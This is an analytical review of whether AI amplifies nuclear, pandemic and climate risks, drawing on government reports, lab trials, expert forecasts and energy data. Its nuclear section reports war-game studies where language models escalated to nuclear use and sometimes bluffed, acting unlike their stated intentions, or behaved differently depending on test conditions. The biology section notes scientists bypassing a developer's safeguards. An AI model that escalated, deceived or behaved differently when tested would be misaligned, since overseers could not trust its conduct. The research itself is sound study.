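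Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, told the Senate hearing on the report that humans must remain in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Later, without connecting the two points, she said that the most dangerous threat from Russia was a conflict that escalated to direct fighting and possibly nuclear use.

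The gap is partly due to how the report is produced. Congress requires it by law as a report on worldwide threats to US national security. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with the other intelligence agencies and the wider government, and concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, mostly over the next year. Intelligence agencies study foreign governments and groups, so the report covers what an enemy might do. A fault in an American warning system could also start a nuclear war, but it would be a matter for the Department of Defense. The one-year outlook also misses slow-growing dangers, even more than the UK register's five-year outlook does.

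This is only a partial explanation, because the 2026 report does discuss how American technology might alarm other countries. ODNI writes that Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, would make Washington readier to use force in a crisis. It also expects better American satellites to create a "security dilemma", in which rivals respond with new weapons and more aggressive strategies. Analysts could have applied the same reasoning to AI that tracks missile launchers. They may have done so in classified work, so their public silence doesn't show that they consider the risk small.

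### Official promises of human control

Governments have said more about AI and nuclear weapons in commitments than in threat assessments. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government committed to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In the defence authorisation law for the 2025 financial year, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's order. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

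China endorsed the principle in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for caution in developing military AI. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance.

These promises differ in scope. The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it mainly addresses the risk of a launch that no human ordered. The Nuclear Posture Review also covers actions that inform the decision, including the use of warning systems. But the Review doesn't specify what the human in the loop must do. Its wording could describe either an officer who has 30 seconds to approve a computer's conclusion or a team that checks the raw radar data.

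These promises show that officials consider an AI-controlled launch unacceptable, but they are weak evidence that officials consider it likely, because a government can easily give up something it never wanted. The US military's continued interest in AI for other parts of the process is more revealing. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. His position rules out the least likely way for AI to contribute to nuclear war, but accepts some risk of false or overconfident advice.

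Countries without nuclear weapons have asked for more than promises of human control. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 countries voted for it and fewer than ten against, but the opponents included the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control, so a vote against the resolution doesn't necessarily mean opposition to human control. Nuclear powers are often unwilling to let other countries set rules for their command systems, or to reveal enough about those systems for anyone to check compliance. The resolution is not legally binding, so its practical effect depends on whether the states that opposed it choose to follow it.

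### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI might act if leaders relied on it in a crisis. Five language models were given control of eight invented countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The simulations began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they launched nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its result is weak evidence of how the products people actually use would behave.

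A newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026), used much more capable models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. A model could announce one intention and then act differently, so Payne could study bluffing as well as violence. In about 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield. Attacks with strategic weapons, the kind that destroy cities, were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing.

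Payne also found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Testers who had run only the open-ended games would have wrongly concluded that the model was cautious. The same mistake is a risk for any military that wants to approve a system for use in a crisis, when deadlines are likely.

The 95% figure comes from games that all began with a crisis between nuclear powers, included nuclear weapons as an option, and did not let humans overrule the models. It is therefore not the chance that AI would cause a nuclear war. To estimate that chance, a researcher would also need to know how often such crises happen and how often leaders would follow a model's advice.

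It is also unclear how differently people would have behaved in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but differed significantly in particular actions and could be more aggressive. Human players don't face real deaths either, so even a close match would not show that models behave like a president in a war.

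These studies are therefore better evidence of the quality of a language model's advice than of how states would behave. They give reason to worry that a model would describe using nuclear weapons as one more step in a contest. Real leaders have avoided that step in every crisis since 1945, and their restraint is hard to reproduce in a game where nothing is at stake.

### How AI could lower the risk

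The same simulations might help strategists avoid mistakes. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that researchers could use AI to simulate large numbers of crises and find out where ideas about deterrence fail. Human war games are slow and expensive, so experts usually have few results to learn from. RUSI wants people to keep making the actual decisions. Its proposal is promising, but Payne's and Lamparth's results show its main weakness. If models escalate more readily than people do, that error will recur throughout the simulations, however many researchers run.

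Better warning would reduce the risk more directly. AI could compare data from many sensors and recognise false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds, a scientific rocket or a faulty computer chip sooner than a tired officer could. Fewer false alarms would then reach leaders, and they might have several more minutes to think.

How much this helps depends on how people respond to the improvement. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years and its leaders would act on one in a hundred of them. The annual chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1%. If AI cuts false alarms to one every 50 years, the chance falls to 0.02%. But if leaders trust the better system so much that they would act on one false alarm in 20, the chance returns to 0.1%, and the multiplier *k* for this route is exactly 1.

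Verification is the other main opportunity. Countries that limit their arsenals need to know whether their rivals are doing the same, and this has become harder. ODNI notes that Russia suspended the data exchanges required by New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. The treaty expired in February 2026. AI could help analysts find new missile silos in satellite images, or distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. A government that can count its rival's weapons has less reason to assume the worst and build more of its own.

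Counting silos is fairly safe, because a silo can't move and both sides usually know where it is. Counting mobile launchers is riskier, because software that can track them closely enough to verify a limit could also show an attacker where to aim. The most thorough verification would therefore also increase the fear of a disarming strike. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting inspectors count launchers at agreed times and places, without tracking them in between.

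## Pandemics and biological weapons: what official reviews and trials find

A small group might be able to make a biological weapon, whereas only a few governments can start a nuclear war. Officials worry that AI could enable more people to make such a weapon. They usually argue that AI amplifies the risk by spreading scientific knowledge and design skills, while the physical work of producing a dangerous pathogen remains difficult.

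As Willis and colleagues pointed out, better information adds little if an attacker mostly lacks materials or practical skill. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 90% chance of finding the necessary information and then a 2% chance of completing the physical work, which gives a 1.8% chance of success. If AI raised the chance of finding the information to 99%, the chance of success would rise only to 1.98%. If AI instead raised the chance of completing the physical work to 3%, the chance of success would rise by half, to 2.7%. AI could also encourage more people to try, which would increase the risk even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

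### Language models and biological design tools

A general-purpose language model can explain published research and suggest why an experiment failed. Researchers train more specialized models, called biological design tools, on biological data such as protein structures, and use them to predict how molecules behave or to propose new ones.

Language models and biological design tools probably amplify risk in different ways. Language models could make an attack more likely by helping people with little training. Design tools mostly help experts, and could make an attack more severe if used to design something worse than what exists in nature. The distinction is becoming less clear because AI agents can now operate design tools for users who describe what they want in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much these agents help novices.

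Design tools also have far fewer safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any. In another study, researchers judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had high potential for misuse and could be copied by anyone. Filters on commercial chatbots don't prevent people from downloading and misusing these tools.

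In its spring 2026 horizon scan, NTI described "steady, incremental progress" in the tools and noted that AI coding agents were making computational biology easier to enter.

### The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess whether people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Federal Register, 2023). He also asked how AI could help counter these threats, which types of model posed a risk, and how the government should oversee those models. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a 24-page report in April 2024 and released it in June, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

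The office relied on consultation. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led it, told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that her staff had spoken to every major developer of large language models, as well as foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then circulated their findings among federal agencies. They concentrated on chemical and biological threats, partly because the Department of Energy was preparing a classified report on radiological and nuclear ones. Consultation is a quick way to collect expert opinion, but it can't measure uplift, and the AI developers had a commercial interest in the outcome.

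DHS officials concluded that publicly available AI tools could make it easier for attackers to find information on developing and delivering biological and chemical weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). The need for a laboratory was still an obstacle, but officials warned that "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, could reduce it. They also thought that gaps in safety rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether accidental or intended.

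Some chemical and biological models also had high failure rates and produced false information, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). Callahan said on the podcast that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". This seems to conflict with her statement that AI lowers barriers for everyone, including attackers, but she was most likely distinguishing access to information from the ability to make a weapon. She told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that physically creating these threats "remains hard", and that she had become less worried after studying the subject. Her judgement applied to the models of mid-2024.

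In nonbinding recommendations, the office called for keeping sensitive biological and chemical data out of the public material that developers use to train language models, and for more oversight of remotely controlled laboratories. Callahan preferred to give developers guidelines and benchmarks for testing their own models rather than have the government test them.

### The National Academies' 2025 report

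In the same executive order, Biden told the Department of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced the results in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order. Trump's officials shared the underlying concern, warning in their AI Action Plan that year that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" (quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*).

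The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed what biological design tools could add to what scientists could already do. It considered three harmful uses, from the simplest to the most complex.

| Harmful use | What AI tools could do | Potential scale of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing toxins and other molecules | Design new ones and redesign known ones | Probably local |
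| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Possibly model a few specific features; too little data for more | Epidemic or pandemic |
| Designing a new virus | Not possible with any available tool; no suitable training data known | Epidemic or pandemic |

AI was therefore most capable at designing toxins, the area with the smallest potential harm. A toxin can't spread from person to person, so even a well-designed one would be unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

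The committee found that AI helped most at the start of research, when scientists generate ideas and designs. Someone must still make the design and test whether it works, and AI does not necessarily make either step easier, though the committee thought better automated laboratories might eventually help. It intended its findings to be used with a 2018 framework that covers the skills and resources attackers need and the chances of limiting the damage. The 2025 study therefore covers one part of the risk, and the committee gave no probability for an attack.

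Its main proposal was an "if-then" strategy. Biological models depend on their training data, so a new dataset can be a sign that a new ability may follow. If scientists collected a worrying kind of dataset, the government would start testing models for that ability. If a model gained it, officials would reassess the risk and consider countermeasures. This would let them prepare early without basing rules on guesses about future technology.

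The committee had concluded that no tool could design a virus. Within a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, the first time anyone had used generative AI to design at the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can design a human pandemic. But it does suggest that official findings on these tools can go out of date quickly.

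### International and British assessments

On biology, Bengio and colleagues mainly found that AI's knowledge has improved faster than the evidence about its practical effects. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, outperformed 94% of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The reviewers still found "substantial uncertainty" about the effect on actual risk. Most early uplift studies had found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and used models that are now old. In a later study, Anthropic found that its model substantially helped people with tasks meant to represent parts of acquiring a biological weapon.

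This research is difficult for legal and practical reasons. A realistic experiment on making a weapon could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers test harmless substitutes. Companies and governments also withhold some of their results. Bengio and colleagues add that most tests cover one AI tool at a time, while a real attacker might combine several. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence "limited and contested".

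The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first assessment of health threats, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, in June 2026. It covers the next five years and borrows techniques from the National Security Risk Assessment. Officials put the chance of an influenza or new coronavirus pandemic in that period above 25%, according to Le Net (2026) in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. That is higher than the national register's score, probably because the register covers only a very severe pandemic. In its headline findings, UKHSA named antimicrobial resistance, not AI, as a key driver of several health risks. British ministers have discussed AI in this field mainly as a defence. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*, they list it among the research areas that could provide "new biosecurity solutions".

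### A trial with 153 novices

Most studies of people using AI for biology have tested planning and finding information, not physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

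The participants worked without guidance on tasks that represented stages in making a virus, although none handled a dangerous one. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence.

These numbers are too small to show that AI made people less likely to succeed. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that the data were compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to an increase of about 2.6 times. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

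The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task as those without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect, but they put the probability of some benefit at 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

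The estimate of 1.4 describes progress on one task in a fully equipped laboratory and is not the multiplier *k* for a pandemic. Participants did not have to obtain materials or carry the work through from start to finish, both of which an attacker would have to do. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't ask experts for help, so a determined attacker with more time might do better.

Novices may have gained so little because they couldn't recognise a wrong answer or didn't know what to ask next. Participants with AI became less convinced of its usefulness during the trial, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows a physical skill better than text can. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed.

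### What the trial can show about newer models

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to inexperienced users of mid-2025 models, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A late-2026 model could have a larger effect without contradicting the trial.

The gap between test scores and practical help is likely to be a more lasting finding. Participants could use o3, which had outscored 94% of specialists on the virology test, yet AI gave them no clear advantage in the core sequence. A higher test score in 2026 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model gives novices more practical help. But part of the gap could close quickly. Models often made mistakes when participants needed exact technical details, and better software can reduce such mistakes. Users are also likely to get better at questioning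 the models. Software can't so easily replace practice with laboratory equipment, although automation might reduce the need for it.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 specialists and skilled forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. After learning the real results, the respondents expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Only repeating the trial could show whether they were right to expect slow progress or had overcorrected after their first mistake.

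### Why developers added safeguards

By the time the trial ended, several companies had already decided to treat their newest models as potentially dangerous in biology. They had set thresholds in advance, and a model that might have crossed one needed stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues describe the main decisions of 2025:

- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as having "High capability", its term for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm".
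- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, the first time it had used that level for a release.
- Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards early, without definitive evidence that their models had reached a dangerous level. They faced the same "evidence dilemma" as governments. Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that further tests would show its model had reached that level. It is very hard to prove that a model could never help anyone, so a decision to add safeguards is weak evidence of how much help the model gives.

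Safeguards can also fail. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards and its regional access restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and the case is not evidence that anyone has used AI to make a weapon. It does show how hard it is for a company to tell a dangerous user from a legitimate researcher.

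### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

None of this evidence gives the probability of an epidemic. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts also gave estimates for several hypothetical situations.

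| Situation | Median expert estimate for 2028 | Compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 times |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | About 4 times |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | About 1.3 times |

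In the influenza scenario, the experts thought safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The safeguards included protection against attempts to bypass a model's restrictions and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA companies screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies only if governments and companies adopt these measures and the measures work. The National Academies committee thought DNA screening needed more research before it could be an efficient control, because AI can help design molecules that existing checks may miss.

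The baseline also differs from *p*, the risk without AI's contribution, because experts gave it as their ordinary forecast for 2028, which already includes any effect they expected AI to have by then. Dividing 1.5% by 0.3% therefore gives the increase over that forecast, not AI's full multiplier. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is also far below the threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe.

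Most participants expected the test result in the second row, AI matching the top virologists, only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3 had already achieved it by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, the median forecast was still 0.3%, well below the 1.5% that this result might suggest for 2028, and it fell to 0.2% after the group learned the results of the laboratory trial. Their survey also counted an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage, a slightly broader definition that should, if anything, have raised the estimate.

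The experts in the first survey may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also greatly help people in a laboratory. If so, o3 met the condition without having the practical effect that worried them. The second group also thought that better laboratory skills would increase risk less. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate for an outbreak would rise to 0.7%, roughly double their original forecast.

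Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the second survey, a quarter of the first-round forecasts were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. The estimate therefore depends far more on which forecasters one trusts than on the fivefold increase from AI.

### How different findings can all be true

The laboratory trial found no significant benefit, yet AI companies said they could not rule one out. Both statements can be correct because they involve different burdens of proof. With an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, researchers must report that the trial has not shown an effect, but a company must still accept that its model might more than double a novice's chance of completing a task.

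The studies also cover different people and stages of work. The National Academies committee looked at design tools, which matter most to trained scientists, while Hong and colleagues tested novices with language models. Anthropic's finding of substantial help comes closest to contradicting the trial, but the company used different tasks and a different measure. People might easily produce a better plan with AI and still fail to carry it out.

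The forecasters considered a wider question than any of these studies, because an epidemic also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one, whether they get caught, and how well health services respond. An expert could fully accept the trial's result and still raise the forecast for 2028 because they expect models to improve and more people to use them. Two findings contradict each other only if they differ about the same models, users and tasks.

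### AI as a defence

AI could also reduce the risk. The National Academies committee expected AI to help health officials detect outbreaks and help scientists develop vaccines and treatments faster. DHS officials suggested using it to trace an attack to its source and monitor compliance with weapons treaties. Callahan said her office already used AI to look for signs of biological threats. Bengio and colleagues think better detection and faster drug development are likely to be key protections, partly because the safeguards on AI models are still unreliable.

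These defences would work against natural diseases as well as weapons, and natural pandemics are much more likely. UKHSA's figure of more than 25% over five years corresponds to at least 5.6% a year, while the experts' estimate for a human-caused epidemic rose by 1.2 percentage points in their worst case. If both kinds of outbreak killed the same number of people on average, AI would have to prevent about a fifth of the deaths from natural pandemics to make up for the extra attacks and accidents. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different definitions. AI would have to prevent a larger share if engineered diseases were much deadlier than natural ones, which is the possibility that matters most for a global catastrophe.

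Defenders face the same physical barrier as attackers. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. The National Academies committee therefore recommended that the government set up in advance a partnership with industry, modelled on the programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, so that scientists would have computing power and AI tools when an outbreak began.

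## Climate and environmental damage: how large AI's contribution is

Researchers can estimate AI's effect on climate change in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂), so it is easier to check than AI's effect on nuclear war or pandemics. In the 2024 US assessment, Willis and colleagues write that AI could worsen environmental damage through its use of energy and materials, and that a system with badly specified goals could speed up mining or deforestation.

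The evidence for these claims is very different. Energy agencies publish figures on the electricity that AI's data centres use, while the danger from badly specified goals is still argued from hypothetical examples. When Willis and colleagues explain in their final chapter how AI amplifies climate risk, they mention only misalignment, a mismatch between an AI system's goals and what people want. Their headline finding on climate therefore seems to depend on the claim with less evidence.

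### Badly specified goals

Willis and colleagues give farming software that maximises output as one example. If its goal assigns no value to forests, it may recommend clearing them. Software that searches for mining sites could ignore environmental damage in the same way. They think such activities are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but they cite a hypothesis that, in an extreme case, AI could use up the resources that civilisation needs.

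They also point out that people already make this mistake without AI. A farmer who clears a forest keeps the profit from the crops, while most of the loss falls on other people. AI could worsen the problem by making it cheaper to clear land. In an invented example, clearing a hectare would bring in $1,000 but cost $1,100, so the farmer leaves the trees alone. If AI cut the cost to $900, the farmer would clear the land, even if the forest was worth $5,000 to everyone else. The farmer ignores the forest's value to others in both cases. A law protecting the forest would work equally well with or without AI.

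Willis and colleagues expect AI to help where environmental damage results from poor information or poor decisions. It would help less in the farmer's case, because the information is correct and the damaging decision is profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes environmental risk among its six catastrophic AI risks and maps the steps from hazard to harm, but the map can't show how often anyone would complete them.

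The US researchers judged AI about as likely as people to cause a global environmental catastrophe, but it is unclear from this how much risk AI adds. Suppose people have a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe by a certain date. If AI were an independent cause with its own 1% chance, the total would be 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double. If AI were only a tool that people used while causing the same catastrophe, the total would stay at 1%. The examples of farming and mining fit the second case better.

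The judgement is also hard to reconcile with their climate findings. They call the chance of people causing a global environmental catastrophe "high", but put the chance of warming above 4°C, which they think could be catastrophic, at less than 1%. They consider warming of 2°C likely, but catastrophic only for particular places and regions.

### The training figure from 2019

Willis and colleagues illustrate AI's energy use by reporting that training a single model produced about 600,000 pounds of CO₂ (roughly 270 tonnes), while an average person is responsible for 11,000 pounds a year. Both figures come from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum.

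The larger figure was an estimate for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of versions of a model to find a good design, not for an ordinary training run. In the same paper, the estimate for training the language model BERT once was only about 1,400 pounds.

The estimate was also far too high for the search itself. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, which had run the search, calculated that it emitted roughly 3 tonnes, about 88 times less than the estimate. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google tested full-size models on typical hardware, but it had used small models, more efficient chips and a more efficient data centre. Willis and colleagues repeated the old figure three years after the correction.

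Even with the correction, emissions from training can still be large. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and developers have since trained models with far more computing power. But a figure for one model is a poor measure of AI's effect on the climate, because the total also depends on how many models developers train and how much people use them.

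### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That implies they used about 415 TWh in 2024 (485 ÷ 1.17).

The IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh it had projected a year earlier in *Energy demand from AI*. In November 2026 it raised the projection to 1,000 TWh (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The projection has changed little despite a surge in investment, partly because shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections limit how fast companies can build.

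Data centres use large amounts of electricity, but only a small part of the world's total. The IEA puts global consumption at 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7% to about 3%.

Data centres also store files, stream films and run websites, so AI accounts for only part of their electricity use. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused sites to triple by 2030, making up about three-quarters of the growth in data-centre consumption, or some 390 of 515 TWh. On these figures, AI-focused sites used about 190 TWh in 2025 and will use 580 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of data-centre electricity from roughly 40% to nearly 60%. These estimates are rough because they combine two IEA reports and because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

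AI's energy demand is hard to predict because efficiency and use are both changing quickly. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. However, making a video or having an AI agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

### Data centres' share of global emissions

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that electricity for data centres produces about 180 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, out of 35,000 million tonnes from burning fuel worldwide, or about 0.5%.

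The IEA expects data-centre emissions of around 350 Mt by 2035. They could reach 500 Mt if AI is adopted rapidly, IEA analysts wrote in RiEnergia, an Italian energy journal. For comparison, Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* (2026) reports IEA projections that global emissions will stay near 38,000 Mt a year until 2050 under current policies, or fall to 30,000 Mt if governments also carry out the plans they have announced.

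| | Central projection for 2035 | Rapid adoption of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre emissions | 350 Mt | 500 Mt |
| Share of 38,000 Mt | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Share of 30,000 Mt | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The last row probably overstates the share, since global emissions are unlikely to fall to 30,000 Mt by 2035. All the shares also include emissions from data centre work unrelated to AI.

The IEA's total for data centre emissions leaves out backup generators, and e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* notes that it also leaves out emissions from making chips and from the steel and cement in the buildings. Even if including these sources doubled the total, data centres would produce between about 2% and 3.5% of global emissions.

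### From emissions to warming

If data centres emitted 500 million tonnes of CO₂ every year from 2026 to 2100, which is well above their present level, they would emit 37.5 billion tonnes in total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Data centres would therefore add about 0.017°C of warming (37.5 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45).

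The IEA expects warming of about 2.9°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.5°C if governments carry out their announced plans, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). That difference of 0.4°C is more than 20 times the warming from data centres. To add 1°C by 2100, data centres would have to emit about 30,000 Mt every year, or 85% of what the world now emits from burning fuel.

A small rise in average warming could still make an extreme outcome more likely. Suppose the central forecast for 2100 is 2.7°C, the uncertainty follows a bell curve, and there is a 1% chance of exceeding 4°C. Adding 0.017°C to every outcome raises that chance to about 1.08%. The multiplier *k* would then be 1.08, and AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

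Willis and colleagues are therefore right that AI's energy use can amplify climate risk, but the IEA's figures don't support the claim that it does so on a catastrophic scale. The IEA's analysts also thought that fears of AI greatly accelerating climate change were overstated.

### What AI might save

AI could also reduce emissions. Software can find methane leaks in satellite data, choose better routes for vehicles and adjust the heating in large buildings. The IEA estimates that better routes could save drivers 5–10% of their fuel, and that better control of heating and cooling could save around 10% of a building's energy.

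The IEA calculates that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 Mt in 2035 if companies and households adopted them widely. That is four times the 350 Mt expected from data centres. The estimate excludes savings from scientific breakthroughs that AI might help to make, such as a better battery.

The estimate describes a possible outcome rather than an IEA forecast. The IEA found "no momentum" that would ensure widespread adoption and warned that the effect could be marginal. Many energy companies lack staff with digital skills, and much equipment can't share data. The IEA also reported that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups had gone to AI-focused companies.

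Rebound effects could also cancel some of the savings. If self-driving cars were cheap and convenient, people might use them instead of trains and buses, and total energy use could rise even if each car were efficient.

Faster economic growth from AI could have a larger effect than either data centres or rebound. The IEA estimates that it could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. If emissions rose in proportion, the increase would be 350–1,400 Mt, based on today's emissions, and the top of that range would cancel the entire potential saving. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because the IEA expects most of the extra growth to be in service industries in rich countries, where growth requires less energy. It also found that governments' energy policies matter much more than AI's effect on growth.

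### Faster growth and fossil plants that stay open

Some critics find the official projections too reassuring. Christopher Wright, who studies corporate responses to climate change at the University of Sydney, called the expansion of data centres the "nail in the coffin for the planet's life support systems" in Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*.

The IEA's projection that data centres will cause 350 Mt of CO₂ emissions in 2035 depends heavily on electricity becoming cleaner. Data centres now cause about 0.43 tonnes of CO₂ for each megawatt-hour they use (180 Mt ÷ 415 TWh). The projection implies a rate of 0.29 tonnes in 2035 (350 Mt ÷ 1,200 TWh). At the current rate, using 1,200 TWh would cause about 520 Mt.

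Data centres' electricity may not become cleaner quickly. By 2030 the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal to supply around half in China, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. American developers plan to build about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants. If they built them all and ran them 60% of the time, the plants would emit roughly 380 Mt a year, more than the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035. They probably won't build them all. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of gas plants at data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States.

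Average figures can also leave out emissions from old power stations that stay open to meet new demand. If a power company planned to close a coal plant but kept it open because of a new data centre, the data centre would be responsible for all the emissions from the extra years, even if its owner had paid for solar power elsewhere. Coal plants emit roughly one tonne per megawatt-hour, more than twice the current average for data centres. But if such plants supplied all of the 515 TWh of growth expected by 2030, the extra emissions would still be only about 515 Mt, or 1.5% of the current global total.

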